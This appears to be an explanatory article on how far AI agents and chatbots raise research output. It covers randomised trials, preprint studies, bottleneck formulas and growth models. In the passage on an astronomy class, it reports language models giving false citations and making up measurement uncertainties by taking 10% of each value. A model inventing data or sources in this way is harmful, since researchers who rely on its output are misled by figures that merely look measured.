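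The researchers with Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects. They produced an estimated 3.5% more papers, including public working papers, journal submissions and resubmissions, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more. The trial therefore found no clear increase in papers, though it did not rule out a useful one.

The 14% increase amounts to only about three extra projects for every ten researchers over six months. According to 雷峰网's *Anthropic 最新研究*, a Chinese news report, the free subscription raised use of the tool by about 0.9 hours a day, and the team estimated that three extra hours a day led to about one more project in six months. The researchers reported these projects themselves, and people differ on when an idea becomes a project. For example, someone with a new tool may count an afternoon of promising analysis as a project.

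The Claude Code group's papers were no better either. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers on six aspects of quality, and the groups differed by only 0.02 standard deviations. A language model is a questionable judge of social science, but a bias towards papers written with help from another Claude model would have raised the Claude Code group's grades, so it can't explain the lack of improvement.

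MIT's business school paid for the trial, and Anthropic supplied the subscriptions and the computing for the analysis. Massenkoff works for Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study. These ties are less worrying because the trial did not find a large benefit.

### Faster coding and the same amount of writing

The Claude Code group used AI more than the control group mainly in the middle of a project. When describing a recent paper, 34% of the Claude Code group reported using AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The gap was similar for analysis (42% and 35%) and for robustness checks (39% and 28%), which test whether a result survives different assumptions. The two groups used AI about equally often to find ideas and design studies.

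Coding held back only a minority of these researchers. Among those who did not use coding agents, 56% said getting data was at least a moderate constraint on their work and 49% said the same of writing, compared with 34% for cleaning data and coding. In the Claude Code group, 55% said that their work had become faster or coding easier, but only 6% said they had gained time to think or write. A researcher who has time to write only two papers in six months will write two whether they have finished two analyses or three.

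The team suspects that the tool steered people towards coding. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window for typed commands, where asking for a program feels more natural than asking for a dataset or a draft of the discussion section. The trial did not test this, but if it is right, the same model in a different interface might do more to help researchers finish papers.

Among researchers who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial, those given Claude Code produced 23.6% more papers. This fits the idea of a bottleneck, since faster coding should help these researchers most. However, the team had not registered this comparison in advance, and dividing a sample in enough ways will turn up some group with a large gain by chance, so the result is best treated as a good hypothesis to test in the next trial.

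### Researchers who adopted agents by choice

The 248 researchers who already used coding agents did much better than the control group:

| Difference from the control group | Given Claude Code by lottery | Already used agents by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 14% more | 24% more |
| Papers posted, submitted or resubmitted | 3.5% more (not significant) | 27% more |
| Quality of papers | 0.02 standard deviations higher (not significant) | 0.28 standard deviations higher |

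Part of the difference in the last column probably existed before these researchers used agents. Anthropic found in its survey at the start of the study that researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents, and that doctoral students and postdocs used them more than twice as often as tenured professors. A statistical adjustment can account for career stage and discipline, but not easily for ambition, good co-authors or a grant that pays for assistants.

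The timing supports the same conclusion. In that first survey, agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. But the survey took place in February and March, and widespread discussion of Claude Code had begun only in late December, so many of those papers must have been well advanced before the researchers had an agent to help.

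Agents may still have helped the early adopters, because the trial measured the effect of offering people a subscription rather than the effect of using an agent. After six months, 46% of the Claude Code group used a coding agent regularly, but so did 27% of the control group. If regular use raised output by 27%, the 19-point gap in use would raise the group's average by only about 5%, close to the trial's 3.5%. The gap was probably wider during the free months, which would make the expected effect somewhat larger, but that effect could still fall within the trial's confidence interval.

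Early adopters also differed in how they used AI. 雷峰网 reports that they used it to organise material, write and revise as well as to code, so it may have relieved bottlenecks that still slowed the other group. A university that bought subscriptions for everyone probably wouldn't get 27% more papers, at least in the first six months. It might do better if it also taught people to use the agents for more than coding.

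### Whether six months is too short

If a social science project takes 18 months from the first data to a submitted paper, a project that a researcher started in March because of Claude Code could not have become a paper by September. The agent could have raised output only by helping with projects already under way, and researchers had already done much of the coding for those. On this view, the trial was unlikely to find a large effect on papers, and the extra projects are an early sign of papers that will appear in 2027 or 2028.

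This is a strong objection to reading the result as a failure, and it explains the lack of extra journal submissions well. It is less convincing for the quality result, because researchers can add robustness checks to a nearly finished paper in a few weeks. The Claude Code group used AI for such checks more often, yet their papers received the same grades.

The objection also depends on researchers finishing the extra projects at the usual rate. When projects are easier to start, people may start weaker ones and abandon more of them, or finish a new project by neglecting an old one. A follow-up after two years could test this. If the Claude Code group had published about 14% more papers by then, the delay would be the explanation. If the difference were still around 3%, writing and data would be more likely explanations.

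Waiting longer also makes the groups more alike. Among survey respondents unaffected by the free offer, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in early October. If most of the control group uses agents by 2028, a small difference in the number of papers between the groups will be weak evidence about the effect of agents. Researchers running a new trial might struggle to find people willing to go without agents, as Becker and colleagues did when programmers declined to take part in METR's second study.

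### More preprints after ChatGPT

Publication records cover far more people than any trial. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 to see whether scientists posted more papers after they began writing with a language model.

Nobody recorded when each scientist started using a language model, so the team inferred it from the abstracts. It had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the words that people and the model tended to use. It used the differences to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write, and counted scientists as adopters from the month of their first flagged paper.

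The team compared adopters with similar scientists who had no flagged papers, using a version of a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose adopters went from 2 papers a year to 3, while similar non-adopters went from 2 to 2.2. The adopters would probably have reached 2.2 anyway, so the estimated effect is 0.8 papers a year, or 36%. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' output equally, such as the end of the pandemic. It also removes permanent differences between the groups, such as adopters always having been more productive. But the estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

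The estimates were large in all three archives:

| Archive | Preprints in the data | Estimated rise after adoption | Rise for scientists with Asian names working in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1.2 million | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 221,000 | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 676,000 | 59.8% | 88.9% |

For scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. One would expect this pattern if the models helped mainly with writing English, since people who write in a second language have more to gain. This explanation also fits the trial, in which nearly half of the researchers without agents named writing as a constraint. A chatbot that helps with writing could add more papers than an agent that speeds up coding.

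The estimates are probably too high, partly because the team could detect adoption only through submitted papers. A scientist who uses ChatGPT every day but submits nothing is never counted as an adopter, while one who submits six papers has six chances of being flagged, so the recorded date of adoption tends to fall in a productive period. A scientist may also start using a chatbot just after hiring two students, and would have published more without it. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption was not random and that its timing may depend on productivity, and they don't claim to have identified a cause.

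Their data also end before research agents came into wide use, so they are evidence about chatbots that help people write. Because preprints are easy to post, a 36% increase in preprints could come with a much smaller increase in papers that pass peer review.

### Three times as many papers, on narrower topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, a paper in *Nature* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, reports an even larger figure. Natural scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The study covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

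Very little of this concerns language models. The data run from 1980 to early 2025, so about 43 of the 45 years came before ChatGPT was widely available. "AI" in these papers usually meant methods for finding patterns in data, such as support vector machines, which sort measurements into classes, or neural networks that recognise images. AI papers became much more common over time, so recent years count for more than their number suggests, and large language models are among the 15 methods the papers used most. But Hao and colleagues describe their analysis of the latest period as preliminary. They also identified AI papers from titles and abstracts, so a biologist who used ChatGPT to write code without mentioning it would count as a non-user.

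The threefold difference doesn't mean that using AI triples a scientist's output, because scientists with large datasets, good computers and skilled colleagues are more likely both to use machine learning and to publish a lot. The difference remained when the team compared people with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that these advantages explain all of it, but the team says it can't fully establish cause and effect.

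The finding that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics may matter more for judging finished research. A program turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, placing papers on similar subjects close together. The team drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. One unusual paper can change this measure a great deal, but AI research was also more concentrated on a second measure, of how evenly papers are spread across topics.

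A contraction of 4.63% is modest, and it describes the difference between AI papers and other papers, so science as a whole could still cover more topics if there were more papers of both kinds. The narrowing probably occurs because machine learning needs data, so scientists who use it gather around questions with plenty of data. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, a sign that people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

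Language models might not have the same effect, since they can help with questions that have little data. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who began writing with language models then cited more books, slightly newer papers and slightly less famous ones. This is evidence that they read more widely, but they could still be choosing the same questions as everyone else.

### From question to manuscript

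When AI does nearly all of a project, the number of papers no longer depends on how many hours the researcher saves. The best example is OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026, in which a model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems.

Even in mathematics, it is not obvious what to count as output. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The model fully solved about 234 problems, roughly 6% of the 4,000 it attempted. That is still a very large amount of mathematics. No mathematician could try 4,000 open problems, and a low success rate matters less when attempts take little effort and failures are easy to recognise.

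The work left for people is mostly checking the 58% of results, about 216 of the 372, that lack a complete computer-checkable proof. If a specialist needed 20 hours for each, the total would be about 4,300 hours, or more than two working years. For the others, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is much quicker. OpenAI took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release the results and set up a procedure for revising them. It also promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases, so writing up the proofs for other people to use was evidently still a problem.

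Economics has no equivalent of a proof checker. In Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), at the University of Zurich, AI writes complete papers on the effects of public policies, which compete in a tournament. Winning shows that the judge preferred a paper, but a paper can be persuasive and wrong. The project's first 1,000 papers are far too many to check by hand, so *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in this kind of research.

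AI models quickly became much better at finding the errors. Early reasoning models found about 30% of them, the best models of February 2026 found about 83%, and in July a model called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. If 1,000 papers had one such error each, the early models would have missed about 700, the February models about 167 and the July model 10. The 99% comes from a test with one error per case, so it may not hold for papers in which several errors interact. Checkers can also raise false alarms. If they raised five per paper and each took ten minutes to dismiss, people would spend more than 800 hours on the false alarms in 1,000 papers.

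Such checkers make it more plausible that economists could trust AI-written papers, at least for known kinds of error, but they don't make the papers interesting. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. In January, Hall considered it a big deal that AI could collect data, analyse them and write up the results. By November this seemed almost trivial to him, and the open problem was whether AI could decide what to study.

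*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graduate class at the University of Arizona in autumn 2025, in which seven first-year doctoral students each used language models to help with an original project on galaxies. Five of the seven specialised in other branches of astronomy. By the end of the semester, each student had a draft paper with new results on an open question, but none of the drafts was ready to submit.

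About half of the students thought the models had saved them time. The models helped students find a topic and learn the background quickly, but about 20% of the time they returned false citations, wrong links or inaccurate summaries. In one simulation, the models combined settings from two papers into a physically impossible description of the Milky Way's gravity, and the student had to track down the error. When another student asked for the uncertainties of some measurements, a model often made them up by taking 10% of each value.

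No similar class did the same projects without AI, so nobody can tell whether seven drafts was more than usual. Most students also used the models for only 5 to 10 hours in total, and current models are much better. But the class shows that a complete draft can be far from a finished paper, so an agent that produces the draft in an hour could still leave a student with weeks of checking.

### Quality and the load on reviewers

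Most of these studies count papers, and the meaning of a count changes when papers become easier to write. Good writing used to be a rough sign of careful work because it took effort. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each preprint's language and checked whether the preprint had later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex language was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with it.

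The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a large machine learning conference in 2024. Scientists with weaker results may rely more on AI to write them up, so this doesn't prove that AI made the research worse. Either way, polished prose no longer helps editors sort submissions, and those who still need a shortcut may use how famous the authors or their universities are. That would hurt the scientists outside English-speaking countries who gained most from the writing help.

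Reviewers also have more to read. The conference needed about 28,000 reviews, or nearly four for each paper. If submissions rose by 36%, as preprints did among adopters on arXiv, it would need about 10,000 more. At four hours each, the extra reviews would take about 40,000 hours, or 20 working years, and researchers would have to do them in the same weeks in which AI had saved them time. The time savings that authors report don't include this extra reviewing.

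A journal with a fixed number of places would not publish more papers if it received more submissions. Suppose it accepts 100 of 400 submissions. With 36% more, it would receive 544, still accept 100 and reject 444 instead of 300. Many of the rejected papers would go to another journal, where new reviewers would have to read them. Productivity would appear to rise sharply if measured by submissions, but not if measured by publications. The journal might publish better papers because it had more to choose from, but only if its reviewers could still recognise the better ones.

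### Programmers' code and releases

Software shows a similar gap, even though it has no peer review. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. With a 180% increase, each release involved about 2.2 times as much coding as before.

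Some of that extra code may have improved the releases, and some was probably unfinished work or code that people wrote because it had become easy to write. A programmer can publish a release without waiting for an editor, so slow reviewers can't fully explain why finished work grows more slowly than activity. Testing, deciding what users need and fitting new code into an old program also take time, as do finding data and writing in social science.

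Downloads did not rise in line with releases either. The extra releases may have been less useful, or users may have had no time for more software. Scientists' reading time is also limited, so even a 30% increase in good papers could leave many of them unread.

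## From faster tasks to faster science

Coding and data analysis are each only one stage of making software and doing research, respectively. Speeding up a stage can save at most the time it used to take. How much science as a whole gains depends on how large a share of the work that stage was, whether people can move their effort elsewhere, and whether new ideas keep getting harder to find.

### The bottleneck formula

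Let f be the share of research time spent on tasks that agents speed up (the coverage), and let s be the task speed-up. A project that used to take one unit of time still needs 1 − f for everything else, and the agents' tasks now need f/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the idea in the 1960s to explain why adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. The law assumes that a project needs the same amount of every kind of work as before, so extra analysis can't make up for a missing experiment.

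According to Anthropic's November 2026 report, researchers spend 27.6% of their research time on data analysis and 16.0% on writing and communication, so f is 43.6% if agents speed up only these two activities. In a project of 1,000 hours, they take 436 hours and everything else takes 564. If agents make both ten times faster, the 436 hours shrink to about 44, the project takes 608 hours and research becomes 1.65 times faster. If agents made them instant, the project would still take 564 hours, and research would be 1.77 times faster.

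The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if agents speed up everything except data gathering, which takes 28.6% of research time.

| Speed-up of the agents' tasks | Whole project: analysis and writing only | Whole project: everything except data gathering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 5 times | 1.54 | 2.33 |
| 10 times | 1.65 | 2.80 |
| 100 times | 1.76 | 3.41 |
| Instant | 1.77 | 3.50 |

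An agent that doubles the speed of nearly every research task would speed up research slightly more overall than one that makes only analysis and writing five times faster. To double the pace of research, which is roughly the goal of the US government's Genesis Mission, agents would have to speed up tasks that take up at least half of research time, however fast the agents were.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar distinction in a model of AI research. Better technology lets the same computing power do more of the work AI can already do, which raises s. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, which raises f. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so even if no task needed a person, it could overstate how fast AI research would go.

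The formula works for calendar time too, but the shares are then different, since cells can take weeks to grow with little attention.

### Hypotheses waiting for a test

The formula also assumes that people can move the hours they save to the stages that are still slow. A doctoral student who does every part of a project can do this, but a laboratory with one statistician and three technicians may not be able to. If the technicians produce ten datasets a year, the laboratory will finish about ten studies a year no matter how fast the statistician works, until it hires another technician or the statistician learns to run experiments.

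Google's survey suggests that many scientists are in this position. Hall reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that the kinds of tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

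These answers are scientists' impressions, and nobody counted the hypotheses. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory lost a grant or a technician.

Automated laboratories could relieve this bottleneck. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that these laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work involving animals is much harder to automate. They can also be too expensive for many researchers.

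### When analysis replaces experiments

A battery chemist could make and test 30 materials, or simulate 3,000 and make only the 10 most promising. If simulation gets faster, the chemist will probably simulate more and make fewer, and the work will speed up by more than the bottleneck formula predicts.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, researchers use the inputs in fixed proportions whatever they cost, and the bottleneck formula is exactly right.

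Now take an elasticity of 0.5. If analysis and writing become ten times cheaper, researchers use about 3.2 times as much of them for each hour of other work (the square root of ten). The formula becomes:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/√s)²

With the same 43.6% share, making analysis and writing ten times faster now makes research 2.03 times as fast, instead of 1.65. Making them instant makes it 3.14 times as fast, instead of 1.77. These estimates are generous, because writing can't replace an experiment. The speedup still has a limit, as it does for any elasticity below 1. Above 1 there is no limit, because fast enough analysis could replace the experiments altogether.

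The elasticity therefore matters, but there is little evidence about it for most sciences. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it for AI companies, where the two inputs are computing power and researchers' work. In a version of the model that accounts for the growing demands of the largest experiments, the elasticity was about zero. If that is right, a company that automated all its researchers would gain little without more computers. But the estimate depends heavily on how one models AI research, and the data on computing power and wages were limited.

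The elasticity probably also differs between fields. Aircraft engineers can replace many wind-tunnel tests with simulations because they know the equations for air flow, but nobody has equations for how a patient will respond to a new drug.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic used an economic model to estimate how much more research the same budget could produce with AI. 新智元 gives the results for three scenarios:

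| Scenario | Statistics and computer science | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
| AI has its present capabilities and everyone uses it | 2.02 and 1.96 times | 1.41 times (chemistry) |
| AI does 75% of the non-physical work | About 7 and 8 times | 2 to 3 times |
| AI does all the non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

To estimate what AI can do now, Anthropic used a language model to compare pairs of research tasks and judge which one AI could do better. It turned these comparisons into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from games, and matched the scores to five levels of AI involvement, at which AI takes over 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the human hours. By this estimate, AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. These percentages come from judgements about tasks, and nobody timed researchers to check them.

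Under the model's assumptions, a researcher's time costs $95 an hour, an agent's costs $30, and an agent needs 0.2 hours to replace an hour of human work. Replacing $95 of human work therefore costs $6, and 95 divided by 6 is 15.8, which explains the ceiling of about 16. The ceiling would double if agents cost half as much, even if they became no more capable. But if a researcher spent five minutes checking the agent's output for every hour of work it replaced, the cost would rise from $6 to about $14, and the ceiling would fall to 6.8.

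The bottleneck formula gives results close to Anthropic's estimates for present capabilities. With s at 15.8, it gives 1.34 when AI covers 27% of the hours and 1.95 when it covers 52%. Anthropic's corresponding estimates are 1.35 for the arts and 2.02 for statistics.

The formula does not match the highest figures for laboratory sciences. Physical work takes up 38% to 41% of researchers' hours in chemistry, biomedicine, materials science and agriculture. If 40% of the work stayed as slow and expensive as before, even free AI could make research at most 2.5 times as productive. To reach three or four times, researchers would have to replace some of the physical work, for example by using better analysis to get the same answer from fewer experiments. An elasticity of 0.5 would give 3.3 times. How well Anthropic's laboratory figures apply to a given field therefore depends on how realistic that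 much substitution is there.

According to 박, Anthropic's researchers present these figures as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. Walker (2026), in *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times*, adds that the model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses. Even the lowest scenario is far above any gain measured in a trial. Anthropic's trial with social scientists found no clear increase in papers, but the scenario assumes that scientists use AI for everything it can do, and few participants would have done so.

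### Better questions and better designs

AI can also speed up science without saving any time, by making each experiment more likely to succeed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter also called *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. In their model, a team's productivity is the product of four numbers, one for each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles productivity, no matter how much time that stage takes.

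This and the bottleneck formula can both be right, though they seem to conflict, if the four numbers measure each stage's useful output. A laboratory makes twice as many discoveries if twice as many of the molecules it tests work, even if each test takes as long as before. Because the numbers are multiplied, one weak stage also greatly reduces the overall result. A team that designs and tests its molecules superbly will achieve little if it has chosen a protein that plays no part in the disease.

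Agrawal and colleagues think that AI has so far helped most with design, as AlphaFold does. They assume that some stages will need human judgement for about the next ten years, particularly where data are scarce. That assumption was reasonable in March 2026 and still is for much of biology, but it looks weaker for mathematics since OpenAI's October release.

### More papers, with less work on each

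Scientists may well change the kind of work they do, but the calculations so far assume they will only do the same kind of work faster. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) borrow a model that ecologists use to predict when an animal will leave one patch of food for the next. The model predicts that animals will stay longer in a patch when the journey to the next one is longer.

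In their model, a scientist first spends a fixed time finding out how valuable a project is, then either drops it or spends more time turning it into a paper. Some of that time goes to required work, such as formatting and making figures, and the rest to optional improvements, such as follow-up experiments. Each extra month of improvement adds less value than the one before. It is best to stop when another month on the paper would add less value than an average month spent on new projects.

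For example, suppose that discovery and required work take eight months per project, and that spending b more months on improvements realises b/(b + 2) of a paper's potential value. The scientist gets the most value per year by spending four months on improvements, which produces one paper a year at 67% of its potential. If AI cuts the eight months to two, the best choice is to spend two months on improvements. The scientist then produces three papers a year, each at 50% of its potential.

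The scientist's total output still rises, from 0.67 to 1.5 units of value a year. Continuing to spend four months on each paper would give only 1.33. Writing more papers of lower quality therefore makes sense for the scientist in this example. But other people have to review and read three papers instead of one, and the model doesn't include their time.

How AI affects which projects get published depends on what it speeds up. When it shortens discovery, scientists become more selective, because they lose less time by dropping a mediocre project and looking for a better one. When it shortens the required work, they publish results they would previously have left unpublished. In both cases they develop each paper less thoroughly.

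The result reverses if AI speeds up the improvements themselves. If it made them four times faster in the example, the scientist would spend two months on them and realise 80% of the paper's potential. Coding agents can help by running extra robustness checks, though in Anthropic's trial, more frequent use of AI for such checks did not lead to better papers.

Duede and colleagues deliberately assume that AI makes no extra mistakes and costs almost nothing, so the decline in thoroughness in their model does not depend on bad AI. They also assume that journals and universities keep rewarding the same things. If hiring committees judged scientists by their three best papers, for instance, scientists would have less reason to rush. No one has yet tested the model empirically.

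Competition could also change which ideas scientists try to combine. In the growth model of *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), connecting distant fields produces larger gains in knowledge, and AI makes such connections easier. But successful research also creates opportunities for competitors, which can push researchers back towards safer combinations of closely related ideas. For some parameter values, automating more tasks speeds up the growth of knowledge only to a point, after which further automation slows it down. This result shows that such a slowdown is possible, but not how likely it is.

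### Why faster research may not mean lasting faster growth

If scientists did twice as much research every year from now on, technology would not necessarily improve twice as fast for ever. Economists study this with an idea production function, which relates the growth of technology to the amount of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this version:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

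A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that β was 3.1 for the economy as a whole between 1930 and 2015, assuming no duplication (λ = 1). At that value, each time the technology level doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 8.6 times as much research effort. Growth continued because research effort rose by about 4.3% a year, which can sustain technology growth of about 1.4% a year (4.3% divided by 3.1).

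Now suppose that AI doubles the productivity of every researcher once, and that research effort otherwise keeps growing by 4.3% a year. The formula gives:

| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology per year | Technology level compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | The same |
| 10 | 2.1% | 10% higher |
| 30 | 1.6% | 19% higher |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% higher |

Growth doubles at first, then falls back towards its old rate because researchers reach the harder ideas sooner. Researchers remain twice as productive and the gains in technology last, but technology never gets more than about 25% ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

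A much larger one-off gain would still speed up progress dramatically for a while. If research became 16 times as productive overnight, the first ten years would produce roughly as much progress as 53 years at the old rate. A three- or fourfold gain, as in Anthropic's most favourable scenario for laboratory sciences, would produce roughly 22 to 27 years' worth. Amodei forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The comparison is rough, because β may be quite different in biology, and duplicated work would reduce the gains.

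For growth to stay faster, AI has to keep making research more productive. If effective research effort grew by 20% a year instead of 4.3%, technology growth would climb towards 6.5% a year. Codreanu and colleagues similarly describe AI as a possible "invention of a method of invention", which would speed up productivity growth for a long time.

Some models are more optimistic because they leave out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In Agrawal and colleagues' production function, new knowledge is proportional to existing knowledge, which amounts to setting β to zero. A one-off doubling of research productivity then permanently doubles the growth rate. They would regard a rise in long-term growth from 2% to 4% a year as transformational. Evidence that ideas have been getting harder to find is a good reason to expect a smaller effect from a single improvement.

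AI research could be an exception, because better AI can do more of the research that improves AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out when this feedback would make progress accelerate on its own. A 1% improvement in the technology has to make AI capable of enough additional research to improve the technology by more than another 1%. If each round produces a smaller improvement than the one before, the acceleration dies out.

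The paper estimates that the threshold is a 15% increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rough calculation from the previous two years of progress put the actual increase below that. The paper came out in September, before METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so newer data might give a different result.

Bottlenecks also limit how much the economy gains from faster science. Agrawal and colleagues cite a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%, even if AI did the work instantly. The bottleneck formula gives the same answer when f is one third. In a related model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation eventually accelerates growth, but output is only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above after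 40.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for expecting more. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, enough progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could still add up to a century's worth of development in a decade. Fields that depend on experiments could also make large theoretical advances. But this much total progress might not bring some of the most wanted results any closer. A patient waiting for a new cancer drug gains little from a century of progress in mathematics unless some of it speeds up the drug's discovery or its trial.

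## What measured gains would have to show

A forecast that research output will double, or rise tenfold, implies a minimum coverage, the share of research time that agents have to speed up. The bottleneck formula gives this share when rearranged. If G is the gain in output and s is the task speed-up, the coverage f has to be:

f = (1 − 1/G) / (1 − 1/s)

| Gain in output | Tasks 5 times faster | Tasks 10 times faster | Tasks 20 times faster | Instant |
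|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 62.5% | 55.6% | 52.6% | 50% |
| 5 times | 100% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 80% |
| 10 times | Impossible | 100% | 94.7% | 90% |

To double output, agents have to take over tasks that fill at least half of research time, or 62.5% if they make those tasks five times faster. For a tenfold gain, the share has to be more than 90%, or about 95% if they make the tasks twenty times faster. Anthropic's median estimate is that AI could now take over 38% of researchers' hours. Even if AI did all that work instantly, output would rise to only 1.6 times its current level.

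If researchers could replace some slow work with fast analysis, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the 62.5% would fall to 53% and the 95% to 88%.

The Genesis Mission aims to double output within ten years, which means raising it by 7.2% a year. If agents make the tasks they cover five times faster, they would have to cover about 8% of the work after one year, 37% after five and 62.5% after ten. Such a forecast can be tested before the ten years are up, because if agents covered only 20% after five years, output would be 1.19 times its old level instead of 1.41.

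The target is harder to reach if "productivity" means technological growth per researcher. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that this measure has fallen by more than 5% a year on average in the United States, halving about every 13 years. AI would have to add more than 12% a year to offset that decline and double productivity within ten years.

Past automation gives a rough idea of how fast coverage usually grows. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that about 2% of the economy's not-yet-automated tasks are automated each year. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks would take 34 years. Automating half in ten years would require a rate of 6.7% a year, and automating 90% in the same time would require 21%. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic" because they made it with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and it covers the whole economy, not just research. Still, if agents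 took over 2% of the remaining research tasks each year, they would be automating research no faster than earlier technologies automated other work.

### Results for and against wide automation

| What to measure | Result that would support the forecast | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours on tasks chosen in advance, at equal quality | Agents make most kinds of task at least five times faster | Most speed-ups stay below two after checking and repairs |
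| Coverage | Each model generation speeds up tasks that the previous one could not | New models speed up the same tasks further and leave the rest alone |
| Checking time | It shrinks, and people still catch the errors | It stays the same, or shrinks because people miss more errors |
| Finished research | Each researcher produces more results that others can reproduce | Researchers start more projects and write more drafts, but produce no more sound results |
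| Laboratory and field research | Results arrive sooner, or more experiments succeed | Untested hypotheses pile up and discoveries come at the old rate |

Merali's experiment, which gave each professional one of 13 models, is a good template for measuring coverage. Suppose researchers did 30 kinds of task, chosen to represent a whole project, with agents from several generations. If the oldest agent cut the time needed by at least half on 8 kinds of task and the newest did so on 20, coverage would be growing quickly. If both did so only on the same 8, wide automation would look much further away. Such a trial would need many participants, because showing that an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as showing that it exists.

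The time people spend checking agents' work can fall because the agents have become more reliable or because people have stopped looking. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of several judgement calls, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

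Both options were defensible, so the specialists made no mistake by agreeing, but people who follow an agent this readily may also accept its errors. A study of checking time should therefore plant known errors in the agent's work. If researchers caught 18 of 20 planted errors in both 2027 and 2029, and took half as long in 2029, that would be a real saving in checking time.

Counting reproducible results can also mislead if the results are trivial. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports on a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. The agents' research was rigorous but less novel than human work, and they still needed human guidance. Specialists should therefore judge how much each result adds to the field's existing knowledge, as well as whether it is correct.

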